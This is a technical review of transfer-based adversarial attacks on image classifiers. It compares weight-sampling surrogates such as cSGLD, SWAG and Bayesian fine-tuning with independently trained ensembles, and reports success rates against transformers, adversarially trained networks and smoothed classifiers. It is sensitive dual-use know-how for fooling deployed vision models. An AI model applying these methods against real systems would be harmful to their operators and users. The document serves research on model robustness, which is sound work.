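The 49-point gain on CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm exaggerates the value of sampling. There, 59% of the ordinary network's gradients had vanished before the attack began, compared with 3% for cSGLD, so the attack on the ordinary network often had no usable gradient. On ImageNet, almost no gradients vanished for either surrogate, and cSGLD still gained 29 to 33 points, although it trained for 225 epochs rather than 130.

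### What another cycle adds, and another sample

Gubri and colleagues also measured the success rate of L-infinity attacks as they added weight samples one at a time. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 76.58% to 81.56% between the first cycle and the start of the second, then to 87.20% by the end of the second. They conclude that new modes matter and that varying the weights within a mode also helps.

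The first figure is presumably the rate at the end of the first cycle. If so, the first sample from the new mode added 5.0 points, and the next four together added 5.6. Those four samples also raised the number of steps that use the new mode from eight or nine of the fifty, when one of the six samples came from that mode, to 25, when five of ten did. Some of the 5.6 points may therefore come from balancing the two modes, which an attacker could do with one sample from each.

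Adding a sample to each cycle takes much less training than adding a cycle, because each extra sample adds one epoch to its cycle while an extra cycle adds fifty.

On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from new modes, while further samples from the same mode added little. Gubri and colleagues suggest that modes differ more from each other on larger datasets. But one region of an ImageNet network's weight space can still provide a lot of useful variety. In *LGV*, adversarial examples made with 40 checkpoints collected at a high learning rate fooled another ResNet-50 95.5% of the time at the same L-infinity budget. The full cSGLD surrogate, with five modes and more total training, reached 90.8%. The test images differed, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Even so, samples from one cSGLD cycle may add little because the low learning rate keeps them close together, not because the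 region around them lacks useful variety.

### The comparison with Bayesian fine-tuning

Attacks using the ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues fine-tuned had higher success rates than attacks using a cSGLD ResNet-50 on all five ImageNet target models. The table gives these rates in percent for an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Target | cSGLD | Fine-tuning with SWAG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.71 | 97.14 | 18.4 |
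| ResNeXt-50 | 65.11 | 77.93 | 12.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.49 | 80.32 | 18.8 |
| MNASNet | 51.81 | 82.15 | 30.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.11 | 61.15 | 30.0 |

Li and colleagues copied the cSGLD figures from the earlier paper. Those figures are for a surrogate that Gubri and colleagues trained for only three cycles (135 epochs) to save computation. Gubri and colleagues also trained a five-cycle surrogate, which reached 90.77% on ResNet-50 and would reduce the first difference from 18.4 points to 6.4. The two extra cycles may not account for all of that improvement, because the figure for the ordinary ResNet-50 also rose between the same two experiments, from 47.8% to 57.8%. Gubri and colleagues report only the three-cycle version for the other four targets.

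The surrogates also had very different training histories. The cSGLD networks started from random weights and had 45 epochs in each cycle to reach a new mode. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network for ten epochs. Each update used two gradients, so this took about as much computation as twenty ordinary epochs. The network they started with may have been the ResNet-50 target itself, which would inflate the results in the first row but would not directly explain the 30-point leads on MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0.

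The comparison is good evidence that an attacker who has a pretrained network and labelled images should fine-tune that network before training a cSGLD surrogate from scratch. It doesn't show that one wide region is better than several modes, because the fine-tuning objective, the averaged weights and the starting network also differ. Applying the same fine-tuning to networks from several modes would test that more directly.

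### Where cSGLD falls short

The main practical drawback of cSGLD is its training time. It took 225 epochs on ImageNet, whereas adding noise to the weights requires only a downloaded network, and SWAG requires about ten more epochs of training. Li and colleagues describe cSGLD as a form of fine-tuning, although Gubri and colleagues trained from scratch. An attacker might be able to skip the first cycle by using a downloaded network as its result, but neither group tested this.

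The run also produces a fixed set of samples, whereas a Gaussian can supply new ones at every step. A fifty-step attack that uses one model per step can use at most fifty models, so an unlimited supply isn't necessary. But 15 samples appear to be too few, or too similar. When Gubri and colleagues randomly rescaled the skip connections of the three-cycle surrogate's nine samples, as in Ghost Networks, the L-infinity success rate rose on all five targets in the table above, by an average of 9.1 points.

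Adding cycles stops helping fairly soon. On CIFAR-10, the gains became erratic after six cycles, which Gubri and colleagues attribute to correlated samples. Each cycle starts where the last one ended, so successive cycles may find similar modes. The number of attack steps cannot explain the plateau, because a fifty-step attack can use up to fifty samples on any one image, and the runs, which lasted up to 18 cycles, produced only five samples per cycle. Success rates could also still have risen, since an ensemble of 15 independently trained networks reached 97.8%, compared with 92.7% for cSGLD. Gubri and colleagues suggest combining several separate runs, which would give up part of the saving in computation.

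For some architectures, cSGLD did worse than a single ordinary network trained for the same number of epochs. Against another VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, a cSGLD VGG-19 had an L-infinity success rate of 38.7%, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary VGG-19. For MNASNet on ImageNet, the rates were 25.3% and 29.2%. One possible cause for VGG-19 is that the ordinary network was trained with the same optimizer, learning rates and weight decay as the target, while the cSGLD version used five times as much weight decay. Another is that cycles of 45 or 50 epochs are too short for some architectures to reach a good mode before sampling begins.

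## Weight samples from one model compared with independently trained networks

Instead of sampling weights, an attacker can build a deep ensemble by independently training several networks of one architecture from different random starts. This is the natural standard of comparison for weight sampling, because retraining draws directly from the distribution that produced the target. However, every member needs a full training run. The table gives the resource requirements for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The storage figures assume four bytes per weight, or about 0.1 gigabytes per network.

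| Surrogate | Training | Networks it supplies | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | 130 epochs each | One per run | 0.1 GB each |
| cSGLD | 225 epochs from scratch | 15 | 1.5 GB |
| SWAG with rank 20 | 10 extra epochs | Unlimited | 2.2 GB |
| Bayesian fine-tuning with diagonal SWAG | 10 extra epochs, with at least two gradients per update | Unlimited | 0.2 GB |
| Plain noise | None | Unlimited | 0.1 GB |

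SWAG, Bayesian fine-tuning and plain noise all start from a trained network, and training one takes another 130 epochs if the attacker can't download it. Refreshing the batch-norm statistics for 50 noisy copies or SWAG samples adds five epochs of forward passes. That equals about 1.7 epochs of training, because a forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training update. For each noisy copy, the attacker needs to store only a random seed to reproduce the noise and about 53,000 numbers for the refreshed statistics.

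During the attack, independent networks and weight samples can require the same amount of computation. A fifty-step attack computes fifty gradients whether it cycles through 15 independent networks or 15 cSGLD samples, and it needs only one network in memory at a time. FGSM is an exception, since it computes 15 gradients with cSGLD and five with an ensemble of five independent networks.

Training takes far more computation than the attack. Attacking 5,000 ImageNet images for fifty steps takes 250,000 gradients, about a fifth of a training epoch. An attacker would have to craft more than three million adversarial examples to use as much computation as training one network. Independent networks can train in parallel on separate machines, whereas the cycles of a cSGLD run must follow one another, so the same number of epochs can take longer with cSGLD.

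### How many independent networks a cSGLD run is worth

The next table shows how often L-infinity I-FGSM fooled a separately trained ResNet-50 in Gubri and colleagues' experiments.

| Surrogate | Training epochs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 independent network | 130 | 57.8% |
| 2 independent networks | 260 | 74.3% |
| cSGLD | 225 | 90.8% |
| 5 independent networks | 650 | 92.8% |
| 15 independent networks | 1,950 | 98.3% |

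cSGLD came close to the success rate of five independently trained networks while needing less training than two. Fifteen networks had a higher success rate, so cSGLD saves computation but does not match a large ensemble. Independently retrained networks also help attacks transfer outside image classification. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that attack success on a file-type classifier fell from 90% to 35% when the target was a copy retrained with a new random seed, and recovered as the attacker used more retrained substitutes.

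Gubri and colleagues summarize such comparisons with a measure they call T-DEE, short for Transferability-Deep Ensemble Equivalent. It is the number of independently trained networks needed to match a method's success rate, with linear interpolation between whole numbers. For cSGLD in the table above, T-DEE is 4.34. The equivalent ensemble would train for 4.34 × 130 = 564 epochs, and

$$\frac{4.34 \times 130}{225} = 2.51$$

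so it needs 2.51 times as much training as cSGLD. The advantage is smaller for an attacker who can download one ordinary network. The ensemble then has to train only 3.34 more, and the ratio falls to 1.93.

The next table gives T-DEE for cSGLD on all three datasets. PGD here means I-FGSM restarted five times from random points near the image.

| Dataset and norm | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum | PGD | FGSM |
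|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, L2 | 4.91 | 4.69 | 5.00 | 5.81 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4.34 | 4.38 | 4.42 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | >15 | 5.56 | >15 | >15 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 3.76 | 2.88 | 3.74 | 8.72 |
| MNIST, L2 | >15 | >15 | >15 | >15 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 3.42 | 2.79 | 3.26 | >15 |

On ImageNet, these values correspond to 2.51 to 3.46 times as much training. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a cSGLD run and an ordinary network train for the same number of epochs, so T-DEE is also the ratio of training compute. The FGSM values are higher partly because cSGLD averages over more networks in the attack's single step. On ImageNet, it averages over 15, compared with about six for the equivalent ensemble.

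### Why some L2 values exceed 15

A value above 15 means that even 15 independent networks, the most Gubri and colleagues trained, did worse than cSGLD. On CIFAR-10 this result reflects the attack more than the networks, because most of the ordinary networks' gradients had vanished. The L2 version of I-FGSM divides the gradient by its length, and a gradient below the software's numerical tolerance produces little or no usable update.

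Adding networks doesn't solve the problem of vanishing gradients, since 64% of the gradients still vanished when 15 networks were averaged. Momentum mostly solves it, because the attack keeps moving in the direction of earlier gradients when the current one vanishes. With momentum, the L2 success rate of 15 independent networks rose from 62.1% to 93.9%, while that of cSGLD stayed at about 92%. T-DEE fell from above 15 to 5.56, which is a fairer estimate of how many independent networks the cSGLD samples match.

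On MNIST, momentum reduced cSGLD's lead over 15 independently trained networks from 71 points to 5.5. T-DEE is also based on the assumption that the success rate rises with the number of networks. For FGSM on MNIST in L2, the success rate fell from 8.6% with one network to 7.5% with 15, and Gubri and colleagues warn that T-DEE might be unreliable in such cases.

### The figure of 11.6 exaflops

The abstract of Gubri and colleagues' paper reports a larger reduction in computation on ImageNet, from 11.6 exaflops (10¹⁸ operations) for an ensemble to 2.4 for cSGLD, at a success rate of 94%. That rate matches the result for I-FGSM in L2, for which T-DEE is 4.91. Multiplying 4.91 by cSGLD's 2.36 exaflops gives 11.6, so the 11.6 figure appears to be based on 225 epochs per independent network, although each trained for 130. At 130 epochs, the ensemble needs about 6.7 exaflops, or 2.84 times as much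 as cSGLD, which agrees with the ratio the paper reports for the same attack.

The absolute totals also look too low. Dividing 2.36 exaflops by 225 passes over 1.28 million images gives 8.2 billion operations per image, about what a ResNet-50 needs for a forward pass alone. With the backward pass included, the real totals would be about three times as high, but the ratio between the methods would stay the same.

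### Six ways to train a surrogate

Gubri and colleagues compared cSGLD and independently trained networks with four other training methods, again by attacking a separately trained network of the same architecture. The table shows how much training each method takes.

| Method | Regions of weight space | ImageNet epochs | CIFAR-10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | Several | 130 per network | 300 per network |
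| cSGLD | Several | 45 per three samples | 50 per five samples |
| Snapshot ensemble | Several | 45 per network | 40 per network |
| Fast geometric ensembling | One | 130, then 2 per network | 160, then 4 per network |
| SWAG | One | 130, then 10 for all samples | 160, then 140 for all samples |
| Variational inference | One | 130, then 45 for all samples | 300, then 100 for all samples |

Most methods were allowed as much training as three independent networks on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the gains became erratic after six cSGLD cycles, 17 SWAG samples, seven snapshots or 35 networks from fast geometric ensembling. Each method reached that point after 280 to 300 epochs, about as much training as one ordinary network needs. A single run therefore seems to stop adding useful variety at around that point. Adding independent networks kept improving the results well beyond it,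 from 77.6% with one network to 94.8% with five and 97.8% with 15.

Fast geometric ensembling beat cSGLD on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet both it and SWAG fell behind the methods that visit several regions. Gubri and colleagues suggest that the regions are less well connected on larger datasets. A simpler explanation is that low learning rates may have kept the ImageNet networks too similar to one another. On ImageNet, fast geometric ensembling used rates between 0.000001 and 0.0001, at most a fiftieth of its highest rate on CIFAR-10, and SWAG used 0.001, a tenth of its CIFAR-10 rate.

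The *LGV* checkpoints, collected near one ImageNet network at a learning rate of 0.05, support this explanation. Attacks made with them succeeded 95.5% of the time against another ResNet-50, which is between the rates for five and 15 independent networks. *LGV* takes 140 epochs, including those for the original network, while training five independent networks takes 650. The test images differed, but this probably didn't favour *LGV*, since attacks made with a single ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 45.3% of the time in the *LGV* experiments and 57.8% in the earlier ones.

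### Targets with an unknown architecture

In those comparisons, the attacker knows the target's architecture. Gubri and colleagues also held out one of five ImageNet architectures as the target and attacked it with surrogates of the other four, computing one gradient per architecture at each step. For each surrogate architecture, they used either one ordinary network or one cSGLD run, each trained for 135 epochs.

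They also tested each surrogate architecture alone, which separates the effect of adding architectures from that of adding weight samples. The table gives L-infinity success rates in percent. For each target, the single-architecture columns use the architecture that transferred best, so they overstate the success rate an attacker could expect when choosing an architecture in advance.

| Held-out target | Best single architecture, one network | Best single architecture, cSGLD | Four architectures, one network each | Four architectures, cSGLD |
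|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.2 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 92.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 32.2 | 65.2 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.4 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 90.9 |
| MNASNet | 60.1 | 63.7 | 82.3 | 95.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 13.4 | 35.1 | 49.7 | 79.4 |
| Average | 32.1 | 59.4 | 66.3 | 89.6 |

Compared with one ordinary network, weight sampling added 27 points and three more architectures added 34. Doing both added 58, nearly the sum, so each seems to supply variety that the other doesn't. A single cSGLD run needed only a quarter of the training and attack gradients that four ordinary networks did, and averaged only 7 points less.

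Gubri and colleagues used only one ordinary network per architecture on ImageNet because of computational limits. On CIFAR-10, they tried both one and four. The next table gives success rates in percent. The surrogates with four networks per architecture took four times as much training as the others.

| Held-out target | L-infinity, 1 network | L-infinity, cSGLD | L-infinity, 4 networks | L2, 1 network | L2, cSGLD | L2, 4 networks |
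|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110 | 87.0 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 60.4 | 95.6 | 77.1 |
| PreResNet-164 | 88.9 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 60.9 | 95.7 | 77.2 |
| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 49.2 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 46.0 | 40.9 |
| VGG-19 | 45.6 | 45.2 | 59.1 | 27.6 | 42.6 | 40.2 |
| WideResNet | 74.8 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 57.9 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

Under the L2 norm, cSGLD beat four independently trained networks per architecture on every target, but vanished gradients weakened the attacks from the independently trained networks. Under the L-infinity norm, the four networks per architecture did better on all five targets, by less than one point on the two PreResNets, 4.5 points on WideResNet, and 10.6 and 13.9 points on the two VGG networks. No cSGLD surrogate in the test had the same computational budget, so the L-infinity result doesn't show that independent training is the better use of computation.

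The single-architecture results help explain the VGG gap. VGG-16 was the surrogate most closely related to the VGG-19 target. Adversarial examples crafted on four independent VGG-16 networks fooled VGG-19 68.5% of the time, compared with 37.9% for those crafted on a cSGLD VGG-16. VGG was also the family in which cSGLD had trouble matching even one ordinary network of the same architecture.

On VGG-19, the four VGG-16 networks alone did better than all 16 networks together, which reached 59.1%. Similarly, four VGG-19 networks reached 63.1% on VGG-16, compared with 59.8% for all 16. At each step, the full set averages one VGG gradient with three from residual networks, which transferred poorly to VGG. Adding architectures can therefore dilute the most useful one, although an attacker who doesn't know the target can't tell which one that is.

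One cSGLD run beat four independently trained networks in eight of the 20 pairs of different architectures under L-infinity attacks. cSGLD VGG surrogates did better than four independent VGGs against targets outside the VGG family. For example, a cSGLD VGG-19 fooled PreResNet-110 67.1% of the time, compared with 32.4% for four independent VGG-19 networks. The independent VGGs seem to share weaknesses specific to VGG, while the cSGLD samples seem to share weaknesses that other architectures also have.

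### One fine-tuned network against four architectures

Li and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50 had a success rate of 92.21%, compared with 46.58% for an ensemble of four ordinary architectures, but this gap reflects both weight sampling and fine-tuning. They also tested a ResNet-50 with weight noise but no fine-tuning, so the two effects can be separated. The table compares the surrogates' success rates (%) on the same seven ImageNet targets.

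| Target | One ordinary ResNet-50 | Four ordinary architectures | ResNet-50 with noise | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 with SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 39.2 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 97.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.2 | 48.1 | 55.6 | 97.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.6 | 56.4 | 63.5 | 98.0 |
| SENet-154 | 17.7 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 85.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 26.2 | 45.4 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| WRN-101 | 27.2 | 44.1 | 52.4 | 95.4 |
| PNASNet | 12.8 | 32.5 | 27.0 | 77.6 |
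| Average | 26.8 | 46.6 | 50.4 | 92.2 |

With noise alone, one ordinary network slightly outperformed the four-architecture ensemble. That lead is only about 4 of the 46 points by which the full method beat the ensemble. The other 42 came from fine-tuning and SWAG, which could also have been applied to the ensemble members.

Even the 4-point lead depends on how the attack combines the ensemble. The version that reduces the variance between the members' gradients reached 57.5%, ahead of noise alone. The choice of members may also have hurt the ensemble, because a plain average gives a weak surrogate such as MNASNet the same weight as the others. In Gubri and colleagues' tests with half the perturbation budget, an ordinary MNASNet surrogate fooled ResNeXt-50 only 5.1% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a ResNet-50.

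The fairest test would fine-tune all four members. Li and colleagues came closest with their combination of a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet. The average gain was small, but it was between 2 and 3 points on the two hardest targets, SENet-154 and PNASNet, where there was more room for improvement.

### Why more models should help

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, try to explain the benefit of ensembles mathematically. They treat the target and the surrogates as draws from one distribution P over networks. Let L_P(x′) be the average loss on an altered image x′ over all of P, and L_E(x′) its average over the N surrogates. If x* is the image within the budget with the highest L_P, the transferability error of x′ is

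$$\mathrm{TE}(x') = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x')$$

The attacker can't compute L_P and maximizes L_E instead. Adding and subtracting L_E at both images gives

$$\mathrm{TE}(x') = \big[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\big] + \big[L_E(x^*) - L_E(x')\big] + \big[L_E(x') - L_P(x')\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive because x′ has the highest L_E, so the error is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E. This gap is small when the surrogates represent P well. The argument is the usual one about training and test data, with networks in place of training examples and the image in place of the model.

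Yao and colleagues then split the error into parts. For a network that outputs a single number f and a squared loss,

$$\mathrm{TE}(x') = L_P(x^*) - \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x') - y\big)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_P\, f(x')}_{\text{diversity}}$$

where f̄ is the average output over P. They conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are strong and diverse.

The formula supports the advice about diversity less than it seems to. Its variance is over P, which includes the possible targets, and when P is fixed, the attacker can change the variance only by changing the image. A worse attack can also have a larger variance. For example, suppose P contains two equally likely networks, the correct label is 1, and a negative output is a mistake.

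| Outputs | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss | Networks fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 and −1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 |

The second image has the lower transferability error, although it fools only one of the networks. This happens because transfer is measured by average loss, which an attack can increase by raising the loss on a network it has already fooled.

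In experiments, the diversity term contributed little. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three datasets, varying the architecture, weight decay and transformations of the training images, and used them to attack a ResNet-18. The success rate rose as they added surrogates, up to 18 in one attack. But the variance, which is the diversity term, was only about a tenth of the loss during the attack, and on CIFAR-10 it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term as the ensemble grew. It sometimes fell while the success rate rose. Extra surrogates therefore seem to help by leading the attack to an image that raises the loss on networks in general, while their disagreement about the finished image contributes little.

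### What dependence between samples costs

A further result from Yao and colleagues bears directly on the choice between independent networks and samples from one run. It is an upper bound on the transferability error with two terms. One shrinks as the surrogates become more numerous or simpler. The other is

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

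Here β is the largest possible loss, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and α is any number above 1. H_α measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another. If they are independent, H_α equals 1 and the term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Samples from one region are far from independent, since the first one reveals roughly where all the others are. Suppose weight space has m separate, equally likely regions, and all N samples come from one of them. The true joint density of the samples is then m^(N−1) times what it would be if each had picked its region independently. Working this through gives

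$$H_\alpha^{1/\alpha} = m^{(N-1)/\gamma}$$

The logarithm now grows in proportion to N and cancels the 1/N in front of it, so the term approaches β√(18 ln m) as N increases. With only two regions, this limit is about 3.5β. The error can never exceed β, so the bound gives no guarantee however many samples the attacker draws.

This matches the intuition that many noisy copies of one network are less useful than the same number of separately trained networks, but the bound is too loose to settle the comparison. Even with fully independent surrogates and a 5% chance of failure, the dependence term stays above β until there are 92 surrogates, whereas five were enough for a 92.8% success rate on ImageNet. The bound also doesn't account for the possibility that networks in different regions may share most of their weaknesses, as the *LGV* results suggest.

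### Sampling around several networks

An attacker doesn't have to choose between several networks and several samples of each. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, build their attack, DRAP, on the combination. They treat the surrogates as a mixture of groups, each a distribution over the weights of one network, and distinguish diversity between the groups from diversity within them. For the loss ℓ on a given adversarial example and a randomly chosen group i, the total variance splits accordingly:

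$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid i]\big)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid i)\big]}_{\text{within groups}}$$

If the losses are 2.0 and 2.4 on two weight samples from one network and 0.4 and 0.8 on two from another, the variance is 0.64 between the networks and 0.04 within them. Sampling around a single network with plain noise or SWAG produces only the within-network variance.

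The theory behind DRAP bounds the gap between an example's performance on the surrogates and on the targets by a measure of how differently the two sets of networks respond to adversarial examples. In its simplest version, that measure is the largest difference in average loss between the two sets, over all examples that work well on the surrogates. The bound holds almost by definition, because the gap for any such example is one of these differences. The attacker can't calculate the bound because the targets are unknown. Zheng and colleagues use it to guide the choice of surrogates rather than as something to minimize.

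Zheng and colleagues choose four groups of networks that earlier studies had found to have different weaknesses. These are convolutional and transformer-like networks, each in an ordinary version and one trained to resist adversarial examples. Within each group, they collect weights at different points during training, much as SWAG and *LGV* do. The attack uses one sample at a time. Before each step, it finds a small change to the image that makes the current example fail on that sample, then computes the gradient at the changed image. This pushes the attack towards images that still work when slightly disturbed. Zheng and colleagues report that the diverse surrogates and the search for stable images each improve transfer.

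Simpler hybrids have also done better than either of their parts. Two examples are Li, Bai and colleagues' ghost copies of three independent ResNet-50s and the four-architecture cSGLD surrogate in the held-out ImageNet tests. Training that surrogate took 540 epochs. An attacker who can download the four networks could instead give each one ten epochs of Bayesian fine-tuning. This would take about as much computation as 80 ordinary epochs, less than training a single ResNet-50 from scratch.

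## How well the gains survive other targets, other attacks and independent tests

Most of the success rates so far come from attacking convolutional targets with plain I-FGSM. A real target may be a vision transformer or a network trained to resist attacks, and a real attacker would probably use a stronger attack. When later experiments changed these conditions, the advantage of weight sampling usually shrank.

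### Vision transformers

Li and colleagues tested the adversarial examples from their fine-tuned ResNet-50 on four vision transformers, using the same L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target | I-FGSM | ILA++ | LGV | Bayesian fine-tuning with SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 4.7 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 21.7 |
| DeiT-B | 5.9 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 43.5 |
| Swin-B | 5.2 | 14.9 | 12.1 | 21.8 |
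| BEiT | 3.6 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 29.8 |

The average success rate rose from 4.9% to 29.2%, about twice what either rival method achieved. It was still far below the 91.3% that examples made on the same surrogate achieved against convolutional targets.

The result for DeiT-B did not hold up when Li and colleagues tested the same method again in their follow-up. The method fooled DeiT-B only 17.9% of the time, although the rate for plain I-FGSM hardly changed (5.7%). On the other three transformers, its success rate rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. The two papers may have used different trained copies of DeiT-B. Some versions of DeiT are trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, which could make them share more weaknesses with a ResNet-50.

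Low rates on transformers are what the posterior argument would predict, since a distribution over ResNet-50 weights gives a transformer no probability at all.

### Adversarially trained targets

Li and colleagues also attacked four networks whose developers had used adversarial examples in training. The surrogate was still an ordinary ResNet-50 before fine-tuning.

| Target | I-FGSM | ILA++ | LGV | Bayesian fine-tuning with SWAG |
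|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 9.5 | 30.9 | 39.1 | 67.1 |
| Inception v3 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 18.0 | 25.9 |
| DeiT-S | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 11.0 |

Sharing an architecture with the target did not help, since the ResNet-50 target was the hardest of the four and fine-tuning gained less than 2 points on it. The kind of adversarial training seems to matter much more. One of the training methods that Li and colleagues cite for these networks uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and its developers demonstrated it on EfficientNets. If the EfficientNet target came from that work, it was trained for accuracy rather than to withstand attacks. The ResNet-50 and DeiT-S targets, by contrast, each still classify about 35.5% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks with full access to the network.

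Adversarial training minimizes a different loss from ordinary training, so the networks it produces follow a different distribution. Drawing more samples from an ordinary network's posterior won't bring the attacker closer to these adversarially trained networks. In their follow-up, Li and colleagues give a similar explanation and recommend increasing λₑ, the radius of the penalty on the surrogate's sensitivity to pixel changes. The next table shows the effect of increasing λₑ with the weight penalty switched off. The first group contains the follow-up's ten ordinary targets, and the second contains five adversarially trained networks, three of which keep about 55% accuracy under AutoAttack.

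| λₑ | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 71.2 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 74.3 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 66.0 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 47.4 | 22.7 |

No single setting suits both groups. A radius of 10 doubles the success rate on adversarially trained targets but loses all the penalty's gains on ordinary ones, so the attacker has to guess which kind of target to expect. Preparing the surrogate for weight noise has little effect on adversarially trained targets. Raising the weight radius λ from 0 to 1 increased success on them by 0.4 points when λₑ was 0 and reduced it by 2 points when λₑ was 5.

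### Randomized smoothing

A classifier with randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. This guarantees that no change to the image below a certain L2 length will alter the answer. Li and colleagues attacked a smoothed ResNet-50 with a doubled L-infinity budget of 16/255. Their method succeeded 29.3% of the time, compared with 17.6% for LGV, 16.1% for ILA++ and 9.7% for I-FGSM.

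These successes are consistent with the guarantee, because such guarantees on ImageNet typically cover perturbations with an L2 length of a few units at most. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation that uses the full budget on every pixel value has an L2 length of about 24.

Li and colleagues report that the extended method, with input noise and the input penalty, had a success rate of 85.0% on a smoothed ResNet-50, against 26.8% for the original method. Developers normally train smoothed networks on noisy images, so a surrogate that tolerates pixel changes may be more similar to a smoothed network than to an adversarially trained one.

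### Combining weight sampling with other attacks

Weight sampling changes the surrogate, so an attacker can combine it with methods that change the image or the gradient computation. Admix, for example, mixes a small part of another image into the input before computing the gradient. Li and colleagues added three such methods to their fine-tuned surrogate, which averaged 91.3% without them.

| Added method | Without Bayesian fine-tuning | With it | Gain over Bayesian fine-tuning alone |
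|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 42.4 | 92.5 | 1.1 |
| LinBP | 52.7 | 92.1 | 0.7 |
| ILA++ | 62.9 | 94.7 | 3.3 |

Combining Admix with Bayesian fine-tuning gives a success rate 50 points higher than Admix alone, but only about one point higher than Bayesian fine-tuning alone. Part of the reason is that Bayesian fine-tuning already exceeded 97% on five of the ten targets, which left little room for improvement. On Inception v3, the hardest target, success rose from 73.1% to 77.2% with Admix, 80.7% with LinBP and 87.7% with ILA++. Some combinations did slightly worse than Bayesian fine-tuning alone. For example, LinBP lowered the rate on ResNeXt-101 from 94.2% to 92.5%.

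The mixed targets in the follow-up leave more room for improvement, since the original method averaged only 56.1% on them. The table shows how many points each addition gained in Li and colleagues' experiments. SGM (skip gradient method) gives more weight to the gradient that flows through skip connections.

| Addition | Gain for the original method | Gain for the extended method |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 3.9 | 0.7 |
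| SGM | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| LinBP | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| ILA++ | 12.8 | 2.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Input changes therefore still add a good deal to weight sampling alone. More random input variation adds much less once the attack and the fine-tuning already cover input changes. Ghost Networks also improved the cSGLD surrogate.

### A stronger optimizer narrows the lead

An attacker who can add random resizing to weight sampling can also add it to an ordinary surrogate, so the useful comparison is between surrogates that all use a strong attack. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison with a benchmark called TA-Bench. The test is not independent, because the same four people wrote the first paper on the Bayesian attack.

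TA-Bench uses ten architectures, four of them vision transformers, as both surrogates and targets. Each target resizes and crops the image in its own way, which the attacker doesn't know. This lowered the success rate of I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate only slightly, from 13.8% to 12.2%.

Li and colleagues first searched for the best combination of random image changes and momentum. The best one adds uniform noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes, pads and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. It makes one altered copy per step, so it computes no more gradients than plain I-FGSM. They then ran this attack on a ResNet-50 prepared in five ways, including LGV, Bayesian fine-tuning, RFA and DRA. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, and DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that attacks push an image away from the typical images of its class.

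TA-Bench reports the targets' accuracy, but the table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that the targets misclassified, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. For the nine main targets, this percentage is the success rate. For the other two groups, it may include some images that the targets would have misclassified without the attack.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM, 9 main targets | Strong attack, 9 main targets | Strong attack, 15 further targets | Strong attack, 3 adversarially trained targets |
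|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 5.8 |
| LGV | 25.2 | 68.2 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| DRA | 51.5 | 48.9 | 31.2 | 11.7 |
| RFA | 52.5 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 36.6 | 72.9 | 52.9 | 7.0 |

The strong attack raised the ordinary surrogate's success rate by 52 points without any training. Bayesian fine-tuning raised the success rate by 24 points under plain I-FGSM, but by only 9 under the strong attack. LGV's gain fell from 13 points to 4. Random changes to the image can therefore provide much of what these methods gain under I-FGSM, with almost no extra computation.

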